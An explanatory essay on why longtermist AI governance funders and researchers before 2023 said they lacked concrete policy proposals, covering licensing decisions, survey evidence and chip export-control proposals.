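# The shortage of concrete policy proposals in early AI governance careers

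## What was AI governance work before 2023, and what counts as a concrete proposal?

AI governance consists of the norms, laws, policies and institutions, public and private, that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Most AI governance work deals with existing problems, such as who pays when a driverless car hits someone. A much smaller part deals with the risk that far more capable systems could escape human control, help to start a war or do other damage from which civilisation might not recover. Between 2017 and early 2023, the people working on these risks urged students and professionals to take up careers in AI policy, while saying that they did not know which policies to recommend to governments.

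Whether that was odd or sensible depends a lot on what counts as a policy recommendation, a term that covers everything from general hopes to statutory text.

### A small field with one main funder

Most of the funders and advisers discussed here held some version of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority. Many came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. They were concerned about transformative AI, which Muehlhauser defined in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (December 2020) as software that affects the world's course at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software need not think like a person. For example, a fairly limited system would qualify if the United States and Russia used it to automate parts of their nuclear command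 and it accidentally caused a large war, though Muehlhauser hoped that this was very unlikely.

Luke Muehlhauser ran the AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). It became independent in June 2017. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and described its mission as unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

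The notes to Muehlhauser's post list 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly to support AI governance. The earliest went to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and Muehlhauser guessed that less than 35% of that grant supported governance work. The first grant almost entirely for governance paid for work by the economist Robin Hanson in 2016. Open Philanthropy made 17 of the 37 grants in 2020.

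Much of the early thinking came from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford until it closed in 2024. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed within FHI around the political scientist Allan Dafoe. As it grew, the grants on the list went first to Yale for Dafoe in 2017, then to FHI for Dafoe in 2018, and then to FHI for GovAI in 2020. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened in Washington in 2019 and was much closer to government. Muehlhauser classified the grants to CSET as support for better-informed advice to officials and companies.

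The career adviser was 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy also funded in 2018, 2019 and 2020. The same funder paid for a good part of the research and for the advice to pursue it, so when the two agree, their conclusions may not be independent.

AI governance was a very small field before 2023. In 2017, Brundage estimated in *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written for 80,000 Hours, that less than a tenth of AI policy work dealt with the highly capable systems that might come later. The guide's nearly complete list of places for long-term policy research has eight entries, three of them AI laboratories. In 2022, for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, the think tank Rethink Priorities wrote to 229 people it had reason to think knew about the longtermist part of the field, and 107 replied. Even allowing for people the survey missed, the field probably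 numbered in the hundreds.

### Strategy, implementation and the gap between them

In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who recruited for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, offered tentative definitions of the work. He defined AI strategy research as the study of how humanity can best get through the transition to a world with advanced AI, including questions such as whether the outcome would be safer with one powerful actor or several. AI policy implementation was the practical work of advancing a policy in governments, political parties, companies and non-profits, including lobbying, communications and allocating funds.

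Flynn also coined the term "disentanglement research" for turning large, ill-defined questions into ones that other researchers can answer. For example, nobody can say in which futures a law would help until someone has described those futures clearly enough to compare them. AI might improve piecemeal over decades, or it might jump within a short time from roughly its present abilities to well beyond human ones.

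Jade Leung, a fellow researcher who commented on a draft, noticed that the definitions left out policy research, a necessary stage between strategy and implementation. Policy research compares the mechanisms that could put a strategy into effect before anyone begins to negotiate or build alliances. Flynn expected concrete recommendations to follow once the strategic questions became clearer, but by Leung's account, reaching them would take further research. A researcher who has concluded that an AI arms race would be bad still has to choose between policies such as a joint international laboratory and subsidies for developers who admit inspectors.

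Brundage's guide divided the field differently, into researchers, who analyse strategy and also suggest and evaluate solutions, and practitioners, who carry the solutions out. This puts policy research in the same category as speculation about superintelligent machines, though people who are good at one may not be good at the other.

Muehlhauser opened the 2020 post with a case from outside AI in which the same person went from analysis to drafting a bill. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the danger. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote its report, and Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, whose staff already had a similar plan. After the meeting, Carter stayed to draft what became the Nunn-Lugar Act with three of the staff. By 2013 the resulting programme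 had helped to eliminate more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser used the case to show that governing a technology can matter enormously, but declined to present it as a model for AI. Still, it is a good example of policy research done in time, because Carter already knew what to put in a bill when the senators wanted one.

### Four levels of specificity

Someone who says they have a policy to recommend may have an intermediate goal, a policy idea, a concrete proposal or legal text. An intermediate goal is something achievable now, such as a law or an institution, that people pursue because they expect it to improve later outcomes from AI. Rethink Priorities placed such goals between broad aims, such as reducing the risk of AI accidents, and particular interventions. A policy idea names a type of measure, such as licensing, without its details. A concrete proposal specifies who must do what,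 when, under whose authority and with what penalty, in enough detail for a lawyer to turn it into legal text. Legal text is the wording of a bill, an executive order, a regulation or a treaty.

Professional drafters follow much the same sequence. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), a guide for clients from the US House's drafting lawyers, the Office of the Legislative Counsel, starts with the end goal, moves to the specific means of reaching it, and only then covers scope, administration, enforcement, timing and the fit with existing law. The Office warns that legislation is sometimes the wrong tool because a policy is hard to state specifically enough.

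One suggestion is that governments should license the developers of the most capable AI models. The intermediate goal behind it can be stated without mentioning licences. For example, the goal might be for a government to know who is training such models and be able to stop a dangerous one. People have to decide whether reaching that goal would be good, and in 2020 Muehlhauser was unsure about regulation of this general kind. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might favour development in countries with lower safety standards.

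Muehlhauser called this sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. It is separate from uncertainty about whether anyone can achieve the goal. Strategic clarity, by contrast, means knowing which intermediate goals are worth pursuing. Muehlhauser's *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) treats the lack of strategic clarity as a reason for people to give more weight to career capital, the skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that make a person more useful later.

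The policy idea is one level down. In April 2023, Muehlhauser published a dozen such ideas, including one reproduced that year in *Ideas for regulating AI safety*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution: "Track and require a license to develop frontier AI models." ("Frontier" models are the most advanced of their day.) It would require permission in advance, unlike, for example, liability, which applies only after harm has occurred, a contrast drawn in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024). It is also separate from the previous idea on the list, a licence for assembling large clusters of advanced chips. Yet a company's lawyer could not tell from the sentence whether the company needs a licence. GovAI ran into the same difficulty in 2023 when it advised the White House science office. Its *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial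 Intelligence* suggested that deploying frontier models, and perhaps developing them, might one day require a licence, but conceded that defining the scope of such regulation is "challenging".

To get from the idea to a concrete proposal, somebody has to answer at least the following.

| Decision | Some of the options |
| --- | --- |
| Who needs a licence? | The owner of the data centre, the developer, the company that releases the model, or each of them separately |
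| Which models count as the most capable? | Those above a set amount of computing in training, above a set cost, or above a set score on tests of dangerous abilities |
| At what stage? | Before training, before release, or both |
| What must the applicant show? | Secure hardware and premises, test results, a plan for monitoring the model after release |
| Which agency decides? | The Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, or a new body |
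| What is the penalty for going ahead without one? | A civil fine, criminal prosecution, or the loss of other licences |
| What is the legal authority? | A new act of Congress, or powers that an agency already holds |
| When does the duty begin? | At once, or after a period for agencies and companies to prepare |

The answers constrain one another. A regulator can estimate in advance how much computing power a training run will use, but can't measure a model's abilities until training is under way. A threshold based on dangerous abilities therefore works well for a licence to release a model but poorly for a licence to train one. Smith, an analyst at the RAND Corporation with a law degree, argued against relying on licensing at release alone, because a foreign state could steal a powerful model from a poorly secured data centre before its developer released anything. In Smith's example, Microsoft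 would hold one licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need a second to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers.

Choosing an agency is no easier. Commerce had experience with export controls on chips and was setting up the US AI Safety Institute. Energy had the national laboratories, large computers and long experience handling nuclear secrets. But expertise in machine learning was mostly in companies and universities, so whichever department took the job would have had to hire. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI models was "very much in its infancy", so a rule that made a licence depend on passing a test would have required a test that nobody yet knew how to design. Smith proposed making developers prove that they had carried out rigorous evaluations, and paying for research into better ones.

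Legal authority is a research subject of its own. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), examines which existing legal powers could support tracking and licensing of hardware and models. Smith's article maps the decisions carefully and is much more useful than the one-line idea, but it is not yet a concrete proposal because it names no penalty and leaves the choice of agency open.

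Legal text comes last. The operative sentence of a licensing bill might read: "A person may not train a covered model unless the Secretary has issued that person a license under section 4." Almost every noun in it needs a definition. Under the drafting conventions of the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, "means" makes a definition exhaustive and "includes" leaves it open. If "covered model" *means* a model trained with more than a certain amount of computing, a developer who stays just below that amount does not need a license, however dangerous the model. If it *includes* such models, the agency has room to cover others, and developers are less sure which models the law covers. A bill that gives no effective date takes effect on enactment, so without a transitional rule, a company halfway through a training run could be in breach on the day the president signs.

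Governments find these lower levels hard even when they want to act. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account of a draft bill that would let the federal government stop the release of certain models. The negotiators, who included the Senate majority leader, had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government would hold. A month later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models the administration's framework covered, because the administration had not released it. The details of that framework may well exist but not be public.

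Someone who joined a Senate office in 2019 would have faced the same decisions with much less to guide them. A newcomer can get some of the detail from others. Drafting lawyers know how to write a civil penalty, and agency staff know what their department can administer. Neither group can say whether licensing AI developers would make a catastrophe less likely, and the funder and several of the researchers said they didn't know either. What should a person entering government have asked for if nobody could fill in the lower levels and the goal at the top was also in doubt?

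## What did funders and researchers say they lacked, and how widely was the view shared?

The public admissions came mostly from four people at two organisations. Miles Brundage and Carrick Flynn were at FHI in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser was at Open Philanthropy, where Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *Call to vigilance* (2021), was co-chief executive. Their complaints differed, and not all of them said that nobody had any policies to recommend.

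| When | Who, and on whose behalf | Their words | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Brundage, in a guide for 80,000 Hours | "the limited set of good proposals currently available to promote" | Good proposals |
| September 2017 | Flynn, personally | "AI policy implementation is mostly stalled" | Questions clear enough for researchers to answer |
| December 2020 | Muehlhauser, for Open Philanthropy | "We don't have a concrete list of such intermediate goals at this time" | A settled set of goals |
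| 2021 | Muehlhauser, personally | "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue" | Agreement on goals, and people and projects to produce it |
| September 2021 | Karnofsky, in his own name | "many open questions about what actions are helpful vs. harmful" | Knowledge of which actions help |
| February 2023 | Karnofsky, in his own name | "I don't have a ton of tangible suggestions for governments as of now" | Confidence that government action would help |

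Only Brundage complained directly of too few good proposals. Muehlhauser and Karnofsky didn't know which goals or actions would do good, and Muehlhauser added that the field's most experienced people disagreed about this. Flynn thought the underlying questions were too ill-defined for most researchers to make progress on them. These problems need different remedies. Policy analysts and lawyers can write more proposals, but that does little to help a funder who can't tell whether regulating AI would reduce the danger or increase it.

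### Brundage and Flynn in 2017

Brundage made the remark about proposals while comparing jobs. The guide divided AI policy careers into research, work inside governments and companies, advocacy, and recruitment. Brundage judged that research was probably worth more than advocacy for the time being, because there were so few proposals to advocate. That ranking might change later if a solution turned out to need the support of many different parties. The phrase "limited set" also implies that some proposals existed, so Brundage's claim was weaker than the ones the others would make.

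The guide's sample research questions suggest that people in the field were also unsure whether some policies were desirable. For example, Brundage asked what plausible routes there were to limiting the development of autonomous weapons, and whether limiting it was desirable at all, since a ban might push the work underground or towards less responsible developers. Three years later, Muehlhauser called this kind of doubt sign uncertainty. 80,000 Hours now warns readers that the guide is more than five years old and likely out of date.

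Flynn recommended Brundage's guide to readers but was much more pessimistic. Flynn did not know whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI laboratory, or whether developers should be liable for accidents even when they were not at fault (strict liability). Flynn was also unsure whether governments should spend more on AI research. It was hard to know which side of each question to lobby for, though any of these ideas could have been turned into a bill in 2017 without much difficulty.

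Flynn did think three recommendations were robust, meaning they would be good in most possible futures. These were that governments should fund safety research, commit to the principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid arms races. Flynn more tentatively suggested funding joint research projects between governments, based in fairly neutral countries. One reader of the draft warned that even this short list might be controversial.

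The list offers very little that counts as a concrete proposal. Someone advising a minister to avoid an arms race would still have had to say which agreement to sign or which programme to cancel. Brundage, who had complained of a limited set of good proposals, also read the draft and commented that detailed proposals were "unlikely to be robust" at that stage, given how much was unknown about both strategy and the facts. So Brundage doubted that filling in the details would fix the problem.

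Flynn complained mainly about the research that had to come first. Planning for advanced AI meant dealing with "enormous, entangled, under-defined questions" that no established discipline had the methods to answer. He said he had tried this disentanglement research and failed, and had watched more capable people struggle with it too. He could easily recognise good work of this kind once it was finished, but he couldn't tell in advance who would be able to do it. His best advice to people who wanted to try was to read around, find a topic and "do magic".

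A field can have plenty of able people and still have nothing for them to work on, because nobody has yet broken the big questions into pieces that, say, an economist or a lawyer could take on. Flynn thought AI strategy as a whole was in roughly this position. He expected that most people who wanted to help, including extremely talented ones, would find it hard to contribute directly in the near future.

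Some reviewers of the draft doubted that disentanglement was so central. Flynn attributed this to differing views on how many well-defined questions remained and how useful it would be to answer them. Readers also objected after publication. One, who described having an inside view of policy circles, argued that waiting was harmful too, because less careful people would make recommendations in the meantime and gain influence by doing so. But Flynn described a "wide consensus in the community" that, apart from a few robust recommendations, it was important not to propose concrete policy too early. If Flynn was right, the objector was in a minority.

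Flynn has since labelled the essay "No longer endorsed". The label comes without an explanation, so it could apply to the diagnosis, the advice or both. The essay is still good evidence of what someone who recruited for the field believed in 2017, but not of Flynn's current view.

### Open Philanthropy's missing list

Muehlhauser's 2020 post is the only one of the six statements made on behalf of an institution. It appeared on Open Philanthropy's website and uses "we" throughout. In a footnote, Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy had no list of goals because its expectations about how various goals would affect transformative AI were still changing a great deal.

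Open Philanthropy had decided to support some goals, though it had no settled list, and Muehlhauser named two in the footnoted sentence. One was more work on methods for gaining high assurance in advanced AI systems, meaning very strong grounds to believe that a system is safe and secure. The other was making more people aware of how hard such assurance is to get. Neither goal depended on a particular law or specified what officials should regulate.

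Muehlhauser also listed many pieces of existing work that had probably improved the odds of a good outcome, from studies of the chip supply chain to seminars for congressional staff. He presumed that each had helped only very slightly, and that in most cases there was some doubt about whether it had helped at all.

Doubt of this kind directly affected grants, as Muehlhauser's arithmetic shows. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of social benefit. The expected benefit is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If 15 of those 40 percentage points instead belong to an equally large but harmful outcome, the expected benefit falls to (0.25 × 100) − (0.15 × 100) = 10 units. The chance of a large effect is unchanged, but each unit of benefit now costs $100,000, four times as much as before, which may put the grant below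 the funder's threshold.

### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

In his personal 2021 post, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had struggled since about 2015 to find enough good AI governance grants to spend money as fast as it wanted, which he blamed on three bottlenecks.

1. Very few people were sympathetic to longtermism, and fewer still had the skills and interests to work on AI governance. Muehlhauser guessed that there were a few thousand longtermists in the world. (He took an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists, and a survey in which 40% of respondents put the long-term future first.) For comparison, the United States had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters.
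2. Nobody had the strategic clarity or forecasting ability to know which intermediate goals were good value, or even whether they would do more good than harm.
3. It was difficult to design research projects that would help to settle which goals were worth pursuing if the people doing the research weren't longtermists themselves. Occasionally the reason was that the information was dangerous to share. More often, people with different aims simply approached the same question from a different angle.

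Each of these bottlenecks made the others harder to overcome. If Open Philanthropy had known which goals to pursue, the small number of longtermists would have mattered much less, because it could have paid anyone pursuing those goals effectively, whatever their reasons. Most of the AI governance money was already going to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, weren't sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. But finding out which goals to pursue took research, there were few longtermists to do it, and the third bottleneck made it hard to hand the work to anyone else.

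Muehlhauser based his claim about consensus on the hundreds of hours he had spent over the previous few years discussing possible goals with "veterans" of the field. They disagreed about which goals would do more good than harm, and about more basic questions, such as whether faster or slower progress in AI would be safer, and whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with roughly the methods of the day. He suspected that veterans agreed even less than they had a few years before, partly because there were now more of them. He also thought agreement had been harder to reach in AI governance than in Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics.

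I would not expect anyone outside those conversations to be able to check this.

Muehlhauser was better placed than almost anyone to know what senior people in the field believed, but he didn't name them or count their opinions. His claim is compatible with the "wide consensus" Flynn described in 2017, since people can agree that it is too early to choose a policy while disagreeing about every option.

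A lack of consensus is not quite the same as a lack of clarity. Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy could spend large sums on a goal without expert agreement if it was confident enough itself. He took the disagreement among experts as a sign that the questions were hard to resolve.

One reader, who had worked on helping governments make long-term decisions, thought Muehlhauser had misdiagnosed the problem. The reader had recently asked people at several organisations, including GovAI and CSET, where the research gaps were. They repeatedly said that nobody was doing policy research, which the reader defined as setting intermediate goals and working out which policies would achieve them. Some thought another organisation should do it. The reader had found it fairly easy to identify useful goals, such as ensuring that people with influence over AI would be well equipped to make good decisions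 when it mattered.

Muehlhauser agreed that little of this work was going on at any one time. But he replied that people had done a fair amount of it privately over the years, and that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who didn't already like its conclusions. There was no consensus even on the goal of making governments better informed about AI. Some of the people who objected thought it would make little difference, rather than do harm.

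The reply makes the public record harder to interpret, because if much of the analysis was private, outsiders could see the admissions of ignorance but not the attempts to remedy it. The reader's conversations suggest that the shortage existed at least partly because nobody had taken on the job.

### Karnofsky's reluctance

*Call to vigilance* was the last in Karnofsky's series of essays about why this could be the most important century. He closed it by asking readers to take whatever robustly good actions they could, and otherwise to get into a better position to act later, where essays about neglected problems typically ask for something specific. His is the broadest of the six statements, because it covers anything a reader might do about the problem, not only what a government might do.

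In February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote about how governments could get involved. He was "honestly nervous about most possible ways that governments could get involved", partly because governments have a harder time than companies dropping rules that no longer make sense. He still offered a short list of suggestions, most of them meant to have little downside.

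Karnofsky's post came just after this period, but it shows that someone at the top of the field's main funder still held the view at the end of it. It also describes the problem differently from Brundage's guide. Brundage wanted people to develop more solutions so that advocates would have something to promote. A finished licensing bill, with its definitions and penalties filled in, would have partly met that need, but it would probably have made Karnofsky more nervous.

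The six statements are not independent. Brundage, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky all commented on Flynn's draft in 2017, though Flynn warned readers not to take that as endorsement, and Muehlhauser's 2021 post refers back to Flynn's idea of disentanglement. The four could easily have come to share a mistake by reading one another's work.

These funders and researchers also represented only a small part of AI governance. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that relatively few people in the field shared Open Philanthropy's focus on transformative AI. People working on other problems, such as the safety of driverless cars, had no particular reason to feel that they lacked goals.

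### The Rethink Priorities survey

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities put the question to many more people in a survey commissioned by Open Philanthropy. It built the survey on Muehlhauser's two posts and described it as one attempt to increase strategic clarity. Of the 229 people invited, 107 replied (about 47%).

The survey began with a question about each respondent's "theory of victory", the main high-level plan they would propose for getting humanity through the development of transformative AI with good and lasting results. It then listed 53 possible intermediate goals, and respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each. They could also suggest other goals, and they estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

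To show how specific an intermediate goal should be, Rethink Priorities gave examples from global health, such as developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. In *Michael Aird on Strategies for Reducing AI Existential Risk*, a 2023 Hear This Idea podcast interview with one of the survey's organisers, the host gave two examples from AI: getting better at monitoring large computing clusters around the world, and increasing government spending on security features in AI chips. Several different policies could serve either goal.

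The field did not lack candidates, since the list contained 53. One reader who was new to AI governance told Rethink Priorities that the list had made them appreciate how much ground there was to cover. An organiser reported that two training programmes had put the survey report on their reading lists.

Rethink Priorities' public post announcing the survey in March 2023 does not rank the goals or show the spread of opinion on any of them. Rethink Priorities put the ratings in a separate folder, which readers had to ask to see. When a reader asked why, Aird answered that the report explained the reasons and that he had approved every request, generally within a day. By July 2023 Rethink Priorities had opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because Aird's view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual users. A policy on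 sharing the contents still applied.

The spread of ratings would matter most for testing Muehlhauser's claim. A mildly positive average for funding some goal could mean that nearly everyone mildly favoured it, which would be a weak consensus, or that half were enthusiastic and half thought it dangerous, in which case Muehlhauser would be right. Even a low rating can be hard to interpret, because a respondent might give one to a goal that seemed harmless but unimportant.

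Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy thought the lack of clarity was serious enough to ask more than 200 people about it, but the public part of the survey neither confirms nor refutes the claim that there was little consensus.

The survey covered only the longtermist part of the field, so it can't represent AI policy experts in general. More than half of those invited didn't reply, and they may have held different views from those who did.

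The respondents were also not typical of people who know about AI. According to Aird in the Hear This Idea interview, they thought transformative AI was as likely as not by roughly 2042, whereas mainstream machine-learning researchers in a large survey had given a date of about 2060 for a similar milestone. The field was also young, with a median age that Aird guessed was around 26. He had been teaching school mathematics a little over three years earlier and now helped to lead a team that he estimated made up about a tenth of the field.

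Rethink Priorities collected the answers just before or around the release of ChatGPT. An organiser said in a comment on its announcement that later events had changed the situation so much that the report might seem to have odd omissions. The timing makes the results a better record of opinion before 2023, since respondents were not yet reacting to the surge of political interest that followed, but a poor guide to what the same people would have said six months later.

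*New Survey*, a 2023 GovAI survey by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, found much more agreement, but on the different question of what AI laboratories themselves should do. Its 51 respondents, experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, overwhelmingly supported several practices, including assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous capabilities and letting third parties audit it. Someone who supports audits at every laboratory may still be unsure whether a government should require them, who should do them or what should happen to a laboratory that fails one. The survey also came out after ChatGPT had drawn far more attention to the subject, so some of the agreement may have been new.

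Aird, one of the survey's organisers, told Hear This Idea that the field had "a portfolio of decent plans" in varying states of completion. None inspired much confidence that it was at once achievable, sufficient and not going to happen anyway. People in the field did not entirely agree even on his high-level description of what needed doing, and he wasn't fully settled on it himself.

That broadly supports Muehlhauser. But Aird disagreed with some people who had concluded, from talk about how hard it was to get clarity, that there was nothing to do. He thought the existing plans were good enough for some people to act on immediately while others filled in the details. On this view, best guesses could be worth acting on without the confidence that Muehlhauser was looking for.

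Aird also described a much more mundane gap: nobody had yet written down the policy options in one place. He found this odd, and attributed it to the field being so small that no one had got round to it. His team was assembling a database of concrete policy ideas that might reduce the risk from AI and that the US government might be able to carry out within five to ten years.

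## Which policy proposals did exist before 2023?

The most specific item on Flynn's short 2017 list, and the only tentative one, was joint research projects between governments, with open membership and a firm commitment to the common good.

Brundage objected to the joint projects because a large new project might leak information that would otherwise have stayed secret, and working out its details might politicise AI more than was desirable. Governments could instead give money or computing hardware to existing developers who let inspectors in, though he thought this plan had drawbacks too.

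Most of Flynn's list consists of goals, but the joint projects are a policy idea, and so is Brundage's alternative. Researchers and governments published a good deal more between 2018 and 2022, including some work by Flynn and Brundage. Without these other publications, the complaint of scarcity would be hard to dispute.

### Two reports with long author lists

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and states might use AI to do harm, for example by automating targeted phishing emails or turning small drones into weapons. It grew out of a workshop at Oxford the year before. Its 26 authors, including Flynn, came from FHI, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy and various universities and think tanks.

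"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers, that researchers take seriously the harmful uses of their own work, that the field borrow good practices from areas such as computer security, and that more kinds of people be brought into the discussion. Only the first recommendation was addressed specifically to policymakers, and it came with a warning not to impede research unless the benefits justified it.

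An official could agree with all four and still have nothing to put in a bill. This was intentional, as the aim was to point out areas for further study and avoid "highly specific technical or policy proposals that may not be viable".

The more specific policy ideas appear as questions. Should researchers assess the risks of some results before publishing them? Could customers use a powerful system through a central provider without holding a copy of it? When might it be feasible and appropriate to monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that go into AI? At least one of these ideas later became more concrete, when Muehlhauser suggested licences for large clusters of advanced chips in 2023.

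The report covered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. It excluded accidents and the danger that competing developers would cut corners on safety. It therefore left out much of what worried longtermists.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) made more specific proposals in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, but addressed them mostly to companies. They observed that AI developers had adopted plenty of ethical principles that outsiders could not check. As a remedy, they proposed "verifiable claims", meaning statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. For example, a regulator investigating a driverless car crash should be able to trace the steps that led to it.

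The report has 59 authors and ten recommendations. It calls for developers to attack their own systems to find weaknesses (red teaming), pay outsiders who discover bias or safety flaws, and share information about accidents. It also calls for at least one laboratory to measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same.

Only one recommendation was addressed specifically to government, and it called for public funding bodies to pay for much more computing power for academics so that they could test companies' claims. The recommendation on outside audits, which might have interested a legislator, was for a coalition to create a task force to research options for conducting and funding audits. It did not call for audits to be required.

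Most of the ten are policy ideas, and a few are close to concrete proposals for a company. Red teaming, suggested in 2018 as a practice to explore, was now recommended to developers. It has since become routine at the leading AI companies, but it came from computer security and many other people recommended it, so its spread is weak evidence of the report's influence.

The paper covered safety, security, fairness and privacy in general, and catastrophe was only part of that. Muehlhauser nonetheless thought it useful for transformative AI, and in a 2020 post he listed it among "early exploration of concrete mechanisms" that might help with cooperation over AI. He said in the same post that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals, so he evidently saw no contradiction between finding mechanisms promising and not knowing what to aim for.

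### A request for governments to measure AI

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to test AI systems already in use and to track progress in research. Jess Whittlestone worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Jack Clark at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that officials lacked detailed and timely information about AI, and so kept being surprised by it.

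In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark used this work as their model and wanted similar tests to run continuously. They also suggested small pilot projects, such as counting cases of harm from AI nationally, or identifying who controlled the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems.

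The paper's policy idea for monitoring comes with a good list of first steps. A minister could have started several of the pilots with an ordinary research budget. The paper doesn't say which agency should do the work or how much it should cost. This kind of monitoring needs no penalty because it imposes no duty on anyone.

The lack of any duty also limited what governments would have learned. Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to examine what was commercially available and did not want them to have privileged access to companies' internal information. Governments would therefore mostly have missed dangerous models that companies had trained but not released.

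Five years later, *The Closing Window* (2026) goes much further, recommending mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, because otherwise a company could train a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. It also says that research on how AI might cause a catastrophe is still at an early stage, and that standard tests often miss important abilities. Monitoring for catastrophic risk would therefore have been hard in 2021 even with full access.

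Whittlestone and Clark did consider large risks, including the sudden appearance of "strategically transformative capabilities". But they also expected governments to use the same data to compare themselves with rival countries and decide where to invest, which someone worried mainly about an arms race might not have welcomed. Muehlhauser had reported that the field had no consensus even on making governments better informed, so this fairly mild proposal would not have had general support either.

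### Chip-making equipment

Flynn co-wrote one of the most specific proposals of the period. By 2020 he was at CSET, where Saif Khan was studying the supply chain for advanced computer chips.

Chips improve as their transistors, measured in nanometres (nm), shrink. To make small transistors, a factory needs photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. In *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, Khan (2019) identified these machines as a key constraint on China's ability to make chips at 45 nm and below. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential ones.

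The exporting countries already required a licence to ship such machines to China, but officials usually granted it. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, proposed that officials refuse licences by default for this equipment and for other tools that the United States and its allies dominated. They estimated that this would reduce China's share of the world's chip-making capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%.

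Khan and Flynn answered the objection that toolmakers would lose a large customer by arguing that the world would need the same number of chips wherever they were made. If China could not build a factory, a company in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States would build one and buy the machines.

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) worked through the choices an official would face, including how advanced equipment had to be before controls applied to it.

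| Controls cover tools for making chips at or below | Cost of using the chips left outside the controls, compared with 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese spending on the covered tools in 2021 | Khan's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective at first, because China already had many such tools |
| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
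| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | None | Effective in the long term, but perhaps too narrow to matter much |

The 45 nm threshold would do the most damage to China's chip industry, but it would also put the most sales at risk and cover machines that Chinese factories already owned. Khan called it the boldest option and thought a 28 nm or 16 nm threshold would remain effective for longer.

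Khan also specified which country should control which machine. If the Dutch refused to take part, the United States and Japan could restrict other tools instead. Khan wanted Congress to check that officials were refusing licences, and suggested exempting factories in China owned by American or allied companies. Khan also proposed that the countries that made the equipment set up a smaller forum for coordinating export controls, because the main existing one had 42 members, including Russia.

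This proposal is concrete in nearly every respect. It lacks a start date and statutory wording, but it needed no new agency or penalty because export control law already provided both. A proposal to license the training of AI models would have had much less existing law to build on.

The purpose was to keep China dependent on imported chips. Democracies could then withhold chips from particular users, such as the Chinese military or nuclear weapons designers, while still selling them for peaceful commercial use. Khan hoped this would help ensure that AI was developed "safely and ethically", but the case rested on national security, human rights and reliable supplies. It did not depend on the belief that AI might ever escape human control.

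### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department announced an interim final rule restricting China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, a law-journal note). The rule required a "hard-to-get license" to sell advanced chips to organisations in China (Sheehan 2022, *Biden’s Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*) and extended restrictions on chipmaking equipment. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the policy as a landmark in US-China relations.

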